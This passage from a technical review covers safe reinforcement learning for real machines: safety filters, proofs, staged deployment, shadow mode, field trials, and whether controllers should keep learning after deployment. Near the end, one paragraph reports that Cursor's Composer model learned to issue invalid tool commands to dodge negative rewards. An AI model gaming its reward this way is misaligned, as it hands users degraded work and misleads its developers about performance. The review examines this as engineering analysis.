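The perfect record depended on an exact model. A longer version of the study, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), added random disturbances to the reactor's inflow. The reactor then left the set in 0.28% of episodes when the supervisor checked only the predicted next state, but there were again no failures when it checked the worst disturbance within known limits. Each worst-case check took 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer, fast enough for the reactor, which needs a new action every six seconds, but far too slow for a car.

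### Whether a filter interferes with learning

Researchers disagree about whether a policy can still learn properly when a filter keeps changing its actions. Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, argue that projection removes the underlying algorithm's convergence guarantees. The usual policy-gradient proofs assume that the machine carries out the action the policy drew, but after a projection it carries out a different one.

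The proposed alternative is to draw only from the safe actions, for example by drawing from the policy repeatedly until a safe action comes up. This produces an ordinary random policy with zero probability of unsafe actions, so the proofs apply again, though they guarantee convergence only to a stationary point.

Suttle and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated four-rotor drone. Both kept the drone safe. The policy with projection reached its goal when the obstacle was far away or absent, but not when the obstacle stood directly in the way. The policy that drew only from safe actions learned to fly around it.

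*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by treating the filter as part of the environment. The policy then faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which unsafe actions have safe effects, so any algorithm that converges on Markov decision processes in general also converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues had used a similar argument for shields.

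The new result is that the best return with a perfect filter equals the best return that any safe policy can achieve. The filter leaves every safe action unchanged, so the best safe policy is still available to the learner. It also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so no policy can do better under the filter than the best safe policy.

This proof holds only if the filter steps in just when an action would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. A more cautious filter can rule out the best policy. For example, a car kept 5 metres from every wall can never learn to park beside one. The filter must also not change over time and must stay on after deployment, and the machine must start in a safe state. The proof by Suttle and colleagues does not require the largest safe set, but it requires exact knowledge of the safe actions in every state, enough of them to draw from,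 and a way to reach every part of the safe set. Both proofs therefore depend on already having solved the hardest part of the problem, which is working out which actions are safe.

The two results are compatible. Oh and colleagues show that the best safe policy remains available, but training still has to find it. Neural-network training is usually guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, and projection may create more places where it can get stuck. If many different proposals to fly toward an obstacle all lead to nearly the same corrected action, a small change to the policy barely affects the return, so training gets little information about how to improve. This could explain the quadcopter's failure. Suttle and colleagues suspect instead that the policy kept learning the route it would take if the obstacle weren't there. Their two policies also used different probability distributions,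 so projection may not be the only cause.

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, a small car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Exact methods for computing the largest safe set become impractical beyond about six state variables. These tasks have more than 40 observations, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and a fallback policy.

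They compared two filters built from these networks:

- The value-based filter relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. It reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them.
- The rollout-based filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy's actions, and accepted the proposal only if the car could reach a known safe state, such as standing still. It had no violations in any of the five training runs on either task.

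Training with either filter reached final returns at least as high as training without one. In the circle task, the rollout-based filter also sped up learning, probably because without it, driving fast near the wall causes many crashes and yields little useful data. The zero violations depended on simulated rollouts that matched the world the car drove in, which is possible in a benchmark but not on a real machine.

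A separate comparison, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), also found that policies learned faster and performed better if the filter was on during training. These policies also caused less chattering, the rapid switching between the proposed action and its correction.

### Training with a filter and running without one

Some engineers want to use a filter only in training. On a walking robot, a filter uses some of the limited computing power and depends on noisy estimates of the robot's position. Yang and colleagues therefore tried to teach the policy the filter's restrictions. Their simulator applies a barrier filter to every action, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction.

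They tested this on a simple simulated task in which a moving point has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Safety measures in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
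| None | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy trained without any protection. The filter had corrected its bad proposals, so the policy had received good rewards for them. With the filter on, it looked as good as the policy that had also received the penalty.

When the policies ran without the filter, most of their safety came from the penalty. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty beat the one trained with the penalty alone by only 0.8 points, which is within the noise of the test. The gap widened to 4.1 points when random disturbances affected the point's motion in training. The filter also prevented violations during training.

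The researchers then trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk straight at them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the method made it catch its feet and stumble. These demonstrations do not provide a failure rate. In the simpler task, removing the filter raised the share of unsuccessful runs from 1% to 7.3%, so an operator who can keep the filter has good reason to.

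### Proving a controller safe before it runs

If a filter is impractical, engineers can try to prove that the finished policy is safe. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues did this in 2017 with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its target and must decrease at every step. Their method learns a statistical model of the system and finds the states from which the policy will return to the target with high probability. As the method collects data, the model's uncertainty shrinks and the region proven safe grows.

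Suttle and colleagues object that high probability is weaker than a guarantee. According to Oh and colleagues, such methods also generally need a rough model and a safe starting region with a backup controller, and their statistical models scale poorly. The original method also checks the Lyapunov condition on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a two-variable pendulum needs 10,000 checks, while a 14-variable quadcopter would need $10^{28}$.

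*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Junlin Wu, Huan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, 2024) trains neural-network controllers and proves them safe for a limited number of steps. Training starts with a short horizon and extends it as the proofs succeed. In some tasks, the proven horizon was about ten times longer than with earlier methods. But if a controller acts 50 times a second, a 50-step proof covers only one second. The proof also applies to a neural-network model of the machine, so it may not hold on the real machine if the model is inaccurate.

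In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) have engineers prepare a short list of conventional feedback laws, each proven stable. The network only selects which one to use, so they don't have to verify the network itself. When a simulated quadcopter had to hover, the learned selection improved performance, and every policy tested remained safe.

The proof treats each feedback law separately, and each law has its own safe region. A state inside one law's region can lie outside the next law's region, so switching between two safe laws is not necessarily safe. A single Lyapunov function that works for every law on the list would guarantee that switching is safe.

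A proof about a fixed policy also expires when someone retrains it, unlike the proof of a filter.

### Where filters fail

Suppose the filter's model in the braking example assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², but the road is wet and it can brake at only 5 m/s². The car then needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With the wall 35 metres away, the filter calculates 10 metres of spare distance and commands only moderate braking. Even full braking from that point would end in a collision at about 7 m/s. An engineer can prevent this by always assuming a wet road, but the car will then slow down unnecessarily on dry roads.

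A faulty sensor has the same effect. If the measured distance is 3 metres too long, the car can again hit the wall at up to 7 metres per second, even if the filter calculates everything correctly. The learned controller often uses the same sensor, so a single fault can cause errors in both.

Sometimes the filter has no safe action left. If an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead of the car, the inequality requires braking at 10 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver even on a dry road. The filter can only brake as hard as possible, and the car will still be moving at about 9 m/s when it hits the obstacle. The guarantee covers only systems that start inside the safe set and stay within the conditions the engineers assumed.

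A filter can also hide a policy that is getting worse. Suppose the policy proposes one unsafe action a day and the filter misses one in 1,000. The machine then fails about once in 1,000 days. If the policy deteriorates until it proposes 20 unsafe actions a day, the machine will fail about once in 50 days, but it may still run for weeks without an accident. The number of corrections rises twentyfold on the first day at that rate, so operators should record every correction. They should also regularly test the policy in a simulator with the filter off.

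## Deploying in stages with limited authority

An operator can reduce the risk by giving a learned controller very little authority at first. The controller might only make suggestions, or run the machine for a few hours within a narrow range of settings. Each stage risks a little more than the last and should produce the evidence needed to justify the next.

### Stages between the simulator and full use

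In a simulator, the policy usually runs on a desktop computer that can take its time. On a machine, it has to run on a small processor, read real signals and answer on schedule. MathWorks' *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy* describes three tests that introduce these differences gradually:

- In a software-in-the-loop test, the code generated from the policy runs inside the simulation. This can reveal errors in the conversion.
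- In a processor-in-the-loop test, the same code runs on a dedicated board but still controls a simulated machine. This shows whether the policy fits on the board and answers in time.
- In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a model of the machine runs in real time on its own hardware. Engineers can then cut a signal or delay a reading and watch what the controller does.

Timing can constrain the design of the policy. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes controllers that send 10,000 commands a second to a fusion machine. Each command has to be ready within a tenth of a millisecond, so the researchers kept the policy network small.

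All three tests rely on a model of the machine and cannot reveal an error in that model. The later stages use the real machine. In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live data and its choices are recorded, but the fallback keeps running the machine. The learned controller can then recommend actions to a human operator, and later run the machine itself within narrow limits.

MathWorks sets no pass marks for its tests, but the table suggests some for every stage. Up to and including shadow mode, the fallback is already running the machine, so a failed test only sends the learned controller back to an earlier stage.

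| Stage | Begin when | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The policy has passed its final test in the simulator | The code chooses the same actions as the original policy | An action differs and nobody can explain why |
| Processor in the loop | The code matches the policy | Every answer in a long run meets its deadline | The board misses a deadline |
| Hardware in the loop | The board meets its deadlines | The fallback takes over correctly after every simulated fault | A takeover fails or comes late |
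| Shadow mode | Takeovers work | Proposals respect all limits through a full range of operating conditions, and engineers can explain the large disagreements with the fallback | Inputs are missing or proposals break a limit |
| Advice | Operators have time to check each proposal | Accepted advice has the predicted effects | An effect falls outside the predicted range |
| Narrow control | Predictions hold and an operator can take over at any time | The trial has met the failure limit set beforehand and performed at least as well as the fallback | The machine nears a limit, a sensor fails, or performance stays below the fallback's for a set period |
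| Wider authority | There is evidence for the new conditions | Each extension has passed its own trial | Any earlier trigger occurs, or conditions leave the tested range |

Not every stage is possible on every machine. For example, nobody can check the 10,000 suggestions a fusion controller makes each second, so the controller has to go straight from tests without authority to brief periods of control.

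### What shadow mode cannot show

Engineers can find many faulty inputs and badly written limits in the log from shadow mode, before the controller has any authority. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe both kinds of fault in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, from their work preparing and running a learned controller for large buildings. Some sensors were stuck at one value, and others used different units from the limits that applied to them. At times the limits conflicted so badly that the controller had no permitted action.

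The shadow-mode log doesn't include the effects of the learned controller's actions, because the fallback controls the system while the log is recorded. Suppose a learned heating controller has a flaw that makes it choose a target half a degree below the current temperature every hour. In shadow mode, the fallback holds the house at 20°C, so the log shows a target of 19.5°C every hour, which looks harmless. Once the learned controller is in charge, the house reaches 17°C after six hours.

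Rare disagreements can matter too. If the two controllers independently choose different actions in 1% of steps, the log shows 99% agreement. Over 100 steps, however, the chance of at least one difference is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and on average about 37 of the 100 steps come after the first difference. The log may contain nothing like the situations in those 37 steps.

More shadow data does not help if the old controller always does the same thing. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from a controller with fixed rules. A neural network trained on them learned to predict energy use from the building's state, often without using the proposed action. Its prediction error was still small because the actions in the records hardly varied.

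The team therefore tested whether the network's predictions changed sensibly when the action changed. For example, when one chiller (a refrigeration unit) can handle the load, switching on a second should raise the predicted energy use. The engineers checked a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new version of the model. The network still had not learned some of the relationships, so they discarded the old controller's records and trained only on data from the learned controller's actions, although they had about a tenth as much.

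### A month in an occupied house

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) gave a learned controller limited authority over the heating of a house in Indiana. It could change the thermostat setting once an hour, in steps of half a degree, and never below 17°C. The manufacturer's controller still ran the heat pump.

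The researchers had no simulator of the house. They used a month of records to train the controller to imitate the existing one, then let it adjust itself daily while it ran the heating from 23 January to 23 February 2025. They compared it with model predictive control (MPC), which had run in the same house two winters earlier with the same 17°C minimum. The residents wanted 18°C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20°C otherwise, an average of 19.5°C.

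| | Thermostat alone | MPC | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9°C | 19.1°C | 18.3°C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature as well | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Predicted share of people uncomfortable | 7% | 10% | 14% |

More than half of the learned controller's saving seems to have come from keeping the house colder. Neither difference in savings between the two advanced controllers was statistically significant, and the comparison used data from different winters.

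Imitation gave the controller a tolerable start but did not prevent early mistakes. Residents reported discomfort on the second day, after the temperature dropped, and the controller quickly gave more weight to comfort. They reported discomfort twice more in mid-February, when the house was at 18°C, the temperature in their schedule for that hour.

When the trial ended, most of the controller's parameters were still changing, and its model of the house implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. The trial could go ahead anyway because the worst the controller could do was set the thermostat to 17°C. That minimum would not have helped if the heat pump had broken down.

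The month gave 23 usable days of data, partly because communication and sensor faults interrupted the trial five times. The 95% interval for the energy saving ran from about 3% to 38%. Even if no serious failure had occurred on those 23 days, such failures could still happen as often as about one day in eight. These results justify another winter with the same floor, but not removing it.

### Google's data centres and two commercial buildings

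In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind started with a system that only recommended settings for data-centre cooling, and managers decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems. This figure reflects the managers' judgment as well as the system's recommendations, since managers could reject bad ones.

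Operators learned useful habits from the advice, such as spreading the load over more equipment. But following the advice took too much effort, and the operators asked for a system that could act without them (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The next version issued commands every five minutes.

Google restricted this version to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. The program discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked them again. If the program broke a safety limit, the cooling system switched to a neutral state. Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

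Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%, while the number of training examples rose from roughly 12 million to over 80 million. Gamble and Gao attributed the growth to the extra data and planned to widen the limits. But they compared the system with past performance, so other changes at the data centres may have contributed. They also did not report the number of overrides or switches to the neutral state. Those counts would be a better basis for deciding whether to widen the limits than energy savings.

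*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves this system out unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning and not just prediction. But Luo and colleagues, many of them from DeepMind and Google, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

Their tests in commercial buildings had a better design. With the equipment maker Trane, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's fixed rules for three months at each of two sites. They left out the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It returned control to the fixed rules when it had no safe action.

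The team had to write down 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, many of which the building managers had never needed to state precisely. Some of these limits were so tight that the old controller broke them too. An engineer should therefore test the triggers on the fallback's records first, or ordinary operation will set them off.

Savings were smallest in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment runs close to its maximum and the controller has few options. The tests took place as temperatures changed between seasons, so they support using the controller in similar weather, but a heatwave would need its own trial.

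### Plasma and balloons

Tokamak researchers, by contrast, train controllers in simulation, stop updating them, and then let them control the plasma for a second or less. On TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland, the ordinary control system creates the plasma and hands over control after 0.45 seconds. The learned controller then reads 92 measurements and sets the voltages of 19 magnetic circuits.

Tracey and colleagues tested three policies that had to hold the plasma in a fixed shape for one second. The table gives the average error in the shape.

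| Policy | Error in simulation | Error on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The best policy in simulation was second best on the machine, where its error was almost five times as large as in simulation. The researchers suspect that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range used in training. Each machine result comes from a single discharge (one run of the plasma), so the order of the last two policies could also be due to chance.

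In a harder task, a policy had to bring two points in the magnetic field close together. Its error in placing them was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm for an earlier controller. However, the policy lost control of the plasma after 0.58 seconds, and the error covers only the time before that. The policy would have passed an exit test based on accuracy alone.

In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) used even shorter periods of control. They let a frozen policy control the plasma's height during a set window and used the usual controller before and after. The plasma remained stable in every window, across more than ten discharges.

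In seven of the discharges, they compared the last 100 milliseconds under the usual controller with the first 100 under the learned one. The plasma's average distance from its target was typically 1 to 5 millimetres under both, and the learned controller used less voltage every time. If each controller were equally likely to use less voltage, the chance of the learned one doing so all seven times would be under 1%. But the learned controller always ran second, so a steady change in the plasma during the discharge could also explain the difference.

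In one longer window, the plasma drifted and oscillated more once the plasma current began to fall, although the policy was the same. The plasma also moved a long way after the window ended, which Xing and colleagues did not count against the learned controller. An operator should count it until there is evidence of another cause, because a controller can leave the plasma in a bad state when its window ends.

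The successful windows provide little evidence about serious failures. In a recent series of 251 discharges on this machine, 38% ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, mostly because it moved up or down out of control. Ten windows without a failure only rule out a failure rate above about 26% per window, and each window covers a small part of a discharge.

Stratospheric balloons allow much longer trials, because a balloon that moves to the wrong altitude usually loses only some time and can then try another wind. Marc Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2020 on a controller for Loon, a sister company of Google that used balloons to provide internet access. The balloons could not steer sideways, so the controller moved them up or down to catch a useful wind. It learned in a simulator based on past weather and then flew with its policy frozen. In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific,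 it kept balloons near their target better than Loon's previous algorithm did.

### When good simulated results disappear

Good results in simulation can lead operators to deploy a controller that performs worse than the rules it replaces. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller with fixed rules for the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt, over 90 simulated days and three real ones. The learned controller cut operating costs by 18% in simulation but raised them by 4% in the factory. The factory's hot water also fell short of its target temperature by an average of 3.5°C under the learned controller, compared with 1.1°C under the rules.

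Engineers had calibrated this simulator with real data, and over two days its electricity and gas totals were within about 6% of the measured totals. But energy totals can match even if the temperatures at particular moments do not, and a controller acts on the temperatures. Three days are too few to establish the difference in cost, especially since the two real runs started from different conditions, but the result does not support wider use.

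The fallback trigger could not catch this kind of failure. The target water temperature was 70°C, but during production the fixed rules took over if the middle of the storage tank went below 45°C or above 85°C. The controller could therefore perform badly for a long time without setting off the trigger, so operators need a separate trigger for poor performance.

Training on the real machine can narrow the gap between simulation and reality if the controller's authority is small enough. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) describes a learned controller that only adjusts two settings of a conventional one, up to fixed maximum values. On three of four test signals, the version trained on the real machine had errors 12% to 14% smaller than the version trained only in simulation. On the slowest signal, their errors were about the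 same.

### Training wheels for computer systems

In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) propose letting a policy learn in a live system, with a safe policy ready to take over. They compare this to training wheels, which let a child wobble but not fall. The method resembles the Simplex arrangement, except that each takeover also reduces the learner's reward.

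Their example is a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among servers. It can send a second copy of a slow request to another server, which helps when traffic is light but can overwhelm the servers when it is heavy. The method has three parts:

1. A safety condition requires every queue to stay below 100 requests.
2. If a queue reaches 100, the fallback sends each new request to the shortest queue, without copies, until all queues are empty.
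3. The learner pays a penalty for as long as the fallback is active.

The penalty is essential because the fallback performs better than the learner early in training, so without a penalty the learner would learn to break the safety condition to improve its score. Mao and colleagues also proved that a policy that is best without the restriction remains best with it if the policy never enters the unsafe states.

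In a simulation with ten servers, the learner adapted to three sudden changes in traffic or server speed. Response times stayed below the 100-millisecond limit, and the learned policies were about 10% faster on average than the best fixed rule. Without the safeguards, the queues grew out of control within the first 1% of the experiment.

The longest queue passed 100 after each change but stayed below 300. A trigger therefore has to be set well below the actual danger limit. The fallback also works only while the servers have enough total capacity for the incoming requests.

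The approach suits systems that act often, show the results quickly and recover from past mistakes. Mao and colleagues say that self-driving cars lack a fallback that is guaranteed to be safe. A chemical plant may have one, but if the plant takes hours to respond, the learner will gather experience slowly and the fallback may act too late.

### Getting enough evidence from a limited trial

None of these trials ran long enough to show directly that serious failures are rare. At the hypothetical plant in the cost comparison, the learned controller would have to run for more than 20 years without a failure to show that it fails less often than once in 2,500 days.

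A limited trial can provide stronger evidence if a failure requires two things to go wrong. Suppose an accident can happen only if the controller reaches a takeover trigger and the fallback then fails to recover. If the plant runs for 300 days without reaching the trigger, the rule of three puts the chance of reaching it at under 1% a day. If engineers also start 300 test takeovers from states near the trigger and all succeed, fewer than 1% of takeovers fail. Together, these results give

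$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001,$$

or less than one accident in 10,000 days. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in the combined result is at least 90%. Five identical plants could collect the 300 days in two months, and many of the takeovers could take place in hardware-in-the-loop tests if the model of the plant is accurate enough.

The calculation covers only dangers that set off the trigger. If a pipe can crack without any sensor detecting it, the 300 days show only that this happens on fewer than 1% of days. The test takeovers also have to start from states like those the learned controller would leave, including badly disturbed ones.

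## Freezing the controller or letting it learn in operation

A staged trial produces evidence about the policy it tested. After the trial, the operator can freeze that policy or let the controller keep learning in operation. A frozen controller keeps the tested policy even as the machine and its surroundings change. If the controller keeps learning, it can adapt to those changes but may also learn something dangerous.

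### The case for freezing

If a plant's policy passes a test of 30,000 simulated days and then changes every day, within a month the plant is running on a policy that nobody has tested. Learning in operation also prevents operators from pooling evidence across identical plants. Five plants with the same frozen controller add five days of experience with it every day, but if each controller learns from its own plant, there will soon be five different policies, each with only a short record.

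Learning also requires exploration, and a machine in service may not survive every action that the controller tries.

A faulty reward signal can also corrupt the policy of a controller that is still learning. Suppose a heating controller earns more reward for using less energy, and the energy meter sticks at zero. A frozen controller no longer uses its reward, so its policy stays the same, but a learning controller will find that heating appears to use no energy and change its policy accordingly. The new policy will persist after the meter is repaired, until the controller relearns how much energy heating uses.

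### The case for continued learning

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed controllers should never stop learning. They exempt problems where the best policy can be reached, such as checkers, because a program that already plays perfectly has nothing left to learn. Their argument covers what they call measurable deployment, where the controller lacks the memory, computing power or time to find the best policy, and a trustworthy reward signal is still available after deployment.

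They name four ways in which the world departs from training:

- The controller's own actions change its surroundings. When a ride-hailing program sends a driver across town, it changes which drivers are near the next passenger.
- The surroundings change for other reasons, such as the seasons or wear in a robot's joints.
- People change the goal, for example when a regulator tightens a safety limit.
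- Situations arise that training did not contain, including rare disasters that the controller treats as impossible.

According to the big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than anything a controller can represent. If so, new situations are inevitable. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even an unchanging world would then look unpredictable to the controller. They reject the aim of producing a final policy, and instead treat all past experience as training and all future experience as the test.

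A controller that has to follow changes cannot use the shrinking step sizes that the Q-learning theorem requires. Suppose it estimates a reward that has averaged 0 for 1,000 samples and then jumps to 1. With a step of $1/n$, the estimate is the average of all samples so far, so it takes another 1,000 samples to reach 0.5, compared with seven for a constant step of 0.1. But with a constant step, a noisy reward keeps the estimate fluctuating, so the controller may briefly rate a dangerous action above a safe one even though nothing has changed.

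The argument from testing is also incomplete, because conditions can change after a frozen policy passes its tests. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second starts to brake 30 metres from an obstacle. With brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², it stops in 25 metres. Once the brakes have worn down to 6 m/s², the car needs 33 metres to stop, so the same policy makes it hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second. The car's ordinary stops had been getting longer for months, so a controller that learned from them could have started braking earlier.

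Behdin and colleagues conclude that frozen policies are not a safer alternative, because they either degrade or need people to step in, and both carry risks. They argue that learning and safety are compatible, citing work on safe exploration and shields, including the studies by Moldovan and Abbeel and by Alshiekh and colleagues. Those studies show how to make learning safer, but not that a learning controller is safer than a frozen one, which can also have a shield.

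### A pendulum that rusts

The experiment that Behdin and colleagues offer in support uses a simulated rod that hangs from a hinge. A motor has to swing the rod upright and hold it there. At each time step, the rod's angular speed $\dot\theta$ changes by

$$\Big(\frac{3g}{2l}\,y+\frac{3}{ml^2}\,A-b\,\dot\theta\Big)\Delta t .$$

The three terms are the effects of gravity, the motor's torque $A$ and friction. To imitate rust, the researchers made the friction coefficient $b$ grow roughly with the square of time over a run of 250,000 steps.

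One controller learned throughout with a form of SARSA and a constant step size of 0.1. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. On a pendulum without rust, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had converged. On the rusting pendulum, they fell behind, because a policy learned at low friction had never needed the larger torques a rusty hinge requires. The learner stayed close to the best possible performance, and the same trend appeared across 30 runs.

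The experiment shows that a frozen policy's performance can decline when the physics changes faster than anyone replaces the policy. But the conditions suited the learner, which had an exact reward and could drop the rod repeatedly without breaking anything. The frozen policies had also been trained only on the friction present at the time. A policy trained on many simulated versions of the hinge, using Muratore and colleagues' approach, might have handled more rust. Behdin and colleagues correctly reply that such training helps only within the range of conditions it covers, but engineers can often estimate how much a hinge will wear before someone replaces it.

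### Lyft and Cursor

The ride-hailing company Lyft decides which driver to send to each passenger hundreds of millions of times a year. In 2021, it deployed a program that keeps updating its estimates from the results of its own matches. Behdin and colleagues call this the first documented ride-matching system to learn in operation. Before the full rollout, Lyft ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the live system to compare their effects. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million.

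The other commercial case is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, says that it handles over 400 million requests a day and explains its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

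$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25 ,$$

so the program should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor's policy-gradient method needs data from the current version of the policy. The company therefore releases a version, collects users' reactions and uses them to make the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

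These cases show that learning from live use is practical and can be well worth doing. They are weaker evidence on whether a frozen policy decays. Cursor compared its new model with the previous one, and a frozen copy of the new model might have worked as well for weeks. Behdin and colleagues do not report comparing Lyft's system with a frozen copy either.

In 2026, Cursor described a similar batch process for Composer, its model for writing and editing code. Each cycle takes about five hours, and the company deploys the new version only if its results are good. Users therefore always work with a policy that has passed some tests and stays frozen for a few hours. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but they want the controller, rather than people, to decide when and how to update. For a dangerous machine, human control over updates may be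 the part of periodic retraining most worth keeping, because it gives people a chance to test the new policy before it acts.

Composer also shows how easily a reward can prove untrustworthy. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, Cursor reported that the model learned to issue invalid commands to its software tools because this avoided negative rewards. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Engineers fixed both problems by changing the reward. They could wait until the problems appeared because the harm was a less useful coding assistant.

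### When mistakes are expensive

A bad suggestion from Cursor briefly distracts the programmer, and a bad match at Lyft makes someone wait longer. Both companies also learn about their errors quickly and in large numbers. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour cycle contains about 33 million, so an error that occurs once in a million requests will appear about 33 times before the next update. A plant that fails once in 10,000 days provides only one failure to learn from every 27 years.

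The plant's controller would thus learn a lot about running costs but almost nothing about disasters. Suppose that running a reactor slightly hotter saves 100 a day but doubles the daily chance of a failure, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If a failure costs 5 million, the expected cost of failures rises by 500 a day, which outweighs the saving. But the first 100 hotter days have a 98% chance of passing without a failure. In that case the controller's data would show only the saving, and further training would favor raising the temperature again.

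Every reward in this example is correct, but the controller still learns the wrong thing. For severe harm, the signal has to measure how close the machine comes to failure as well as whether it fails. Worn brakes provide such a signal at every stop, but a pipe that cracks without warning provides none, so a controller cannot learn to prevent the first crack. The argument for continued learning therefore applies to dangers that build up gradually and that sensors can measure, but it is weak for rare or sudden ones.

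Elelimy and colleagues propose judging a continual learner on how well it acts in the situations it actually encounters, because nobody can reset the real world and measure a policy's average return over repeated episodes. This seems fair to a controller that has bad luck, but it raises a similar problem, since a rover that drives itself into a crater could still score well from then on. An operator would need to count the loss of the rover separately.

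### Training on the real machine after simulation

Behdin and colleagues give the gap between simulators and real machines as another reason to keep learning after deployment. Simulators get friction and mass slightly wrong, real sensors are noisy, and commands take time to reach the motors. Methods for preparing a policy for these differences still rely on training to close the gap before the robot starts work.

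Continued training on the real machine can help, as it did for the hydraulic actuator. Starting with good training in simulation can greatly reduce the number of real attempts needed. In robotics work that Behdin and colleagues cite, the number a robot needed to learn to grasp objects fell from 580,000 to 5,000. At ten seconds per attempt, that reduces practice from about 67 days to 14 hours.

Much of the gap between a simulator and the real robot can be closed without letting the controller keep learning in operation. If the simulator has the robot's mass wrong by 10%, the error stays the same from day to day. Engineers can train the controller on the real robot for a limited time, freeze it and test the result. Wear, however, continues after that training ends. An engineer should therefore find out whether a controller's errors on the real machine are constant or growing before deciding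 that it has to keep learning.

The mistakes a controller makes while practicing on the real machine also have to be tolerable. A robot that drops a block can pick it up again. The heating controller in the Indiana house could spend a month learning because a minimum temperature limited the harm from its mistakes to discomfort.

### Forgetting safe behaviour

Even if the reward is right and practice takes few resources, a controller can lose safe behavior it had already learned while it learns something new. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of this in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They trained eight algorithms, with five random seeds each, on up to three simulated robot benchmarks in which the task keeps changing but the safety rule stays the same.

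In two of the benchmarks, a robot has to run as far as it can without exceeding a speed limit. One robot resembles half a cheetah and the other a four-legged ant. Every million steps, the robot either loses its front or back legs or gets them back. In the third benchmark, Safe Continual World, a robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

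The established algorithms came from two fields. Safe reinforcement learning supplied methods such as constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost each time it updates the policy. Continual learning supplied elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which protects the parts of the network that mattered for earlier tasks. It trains the network to minimise

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 .$$

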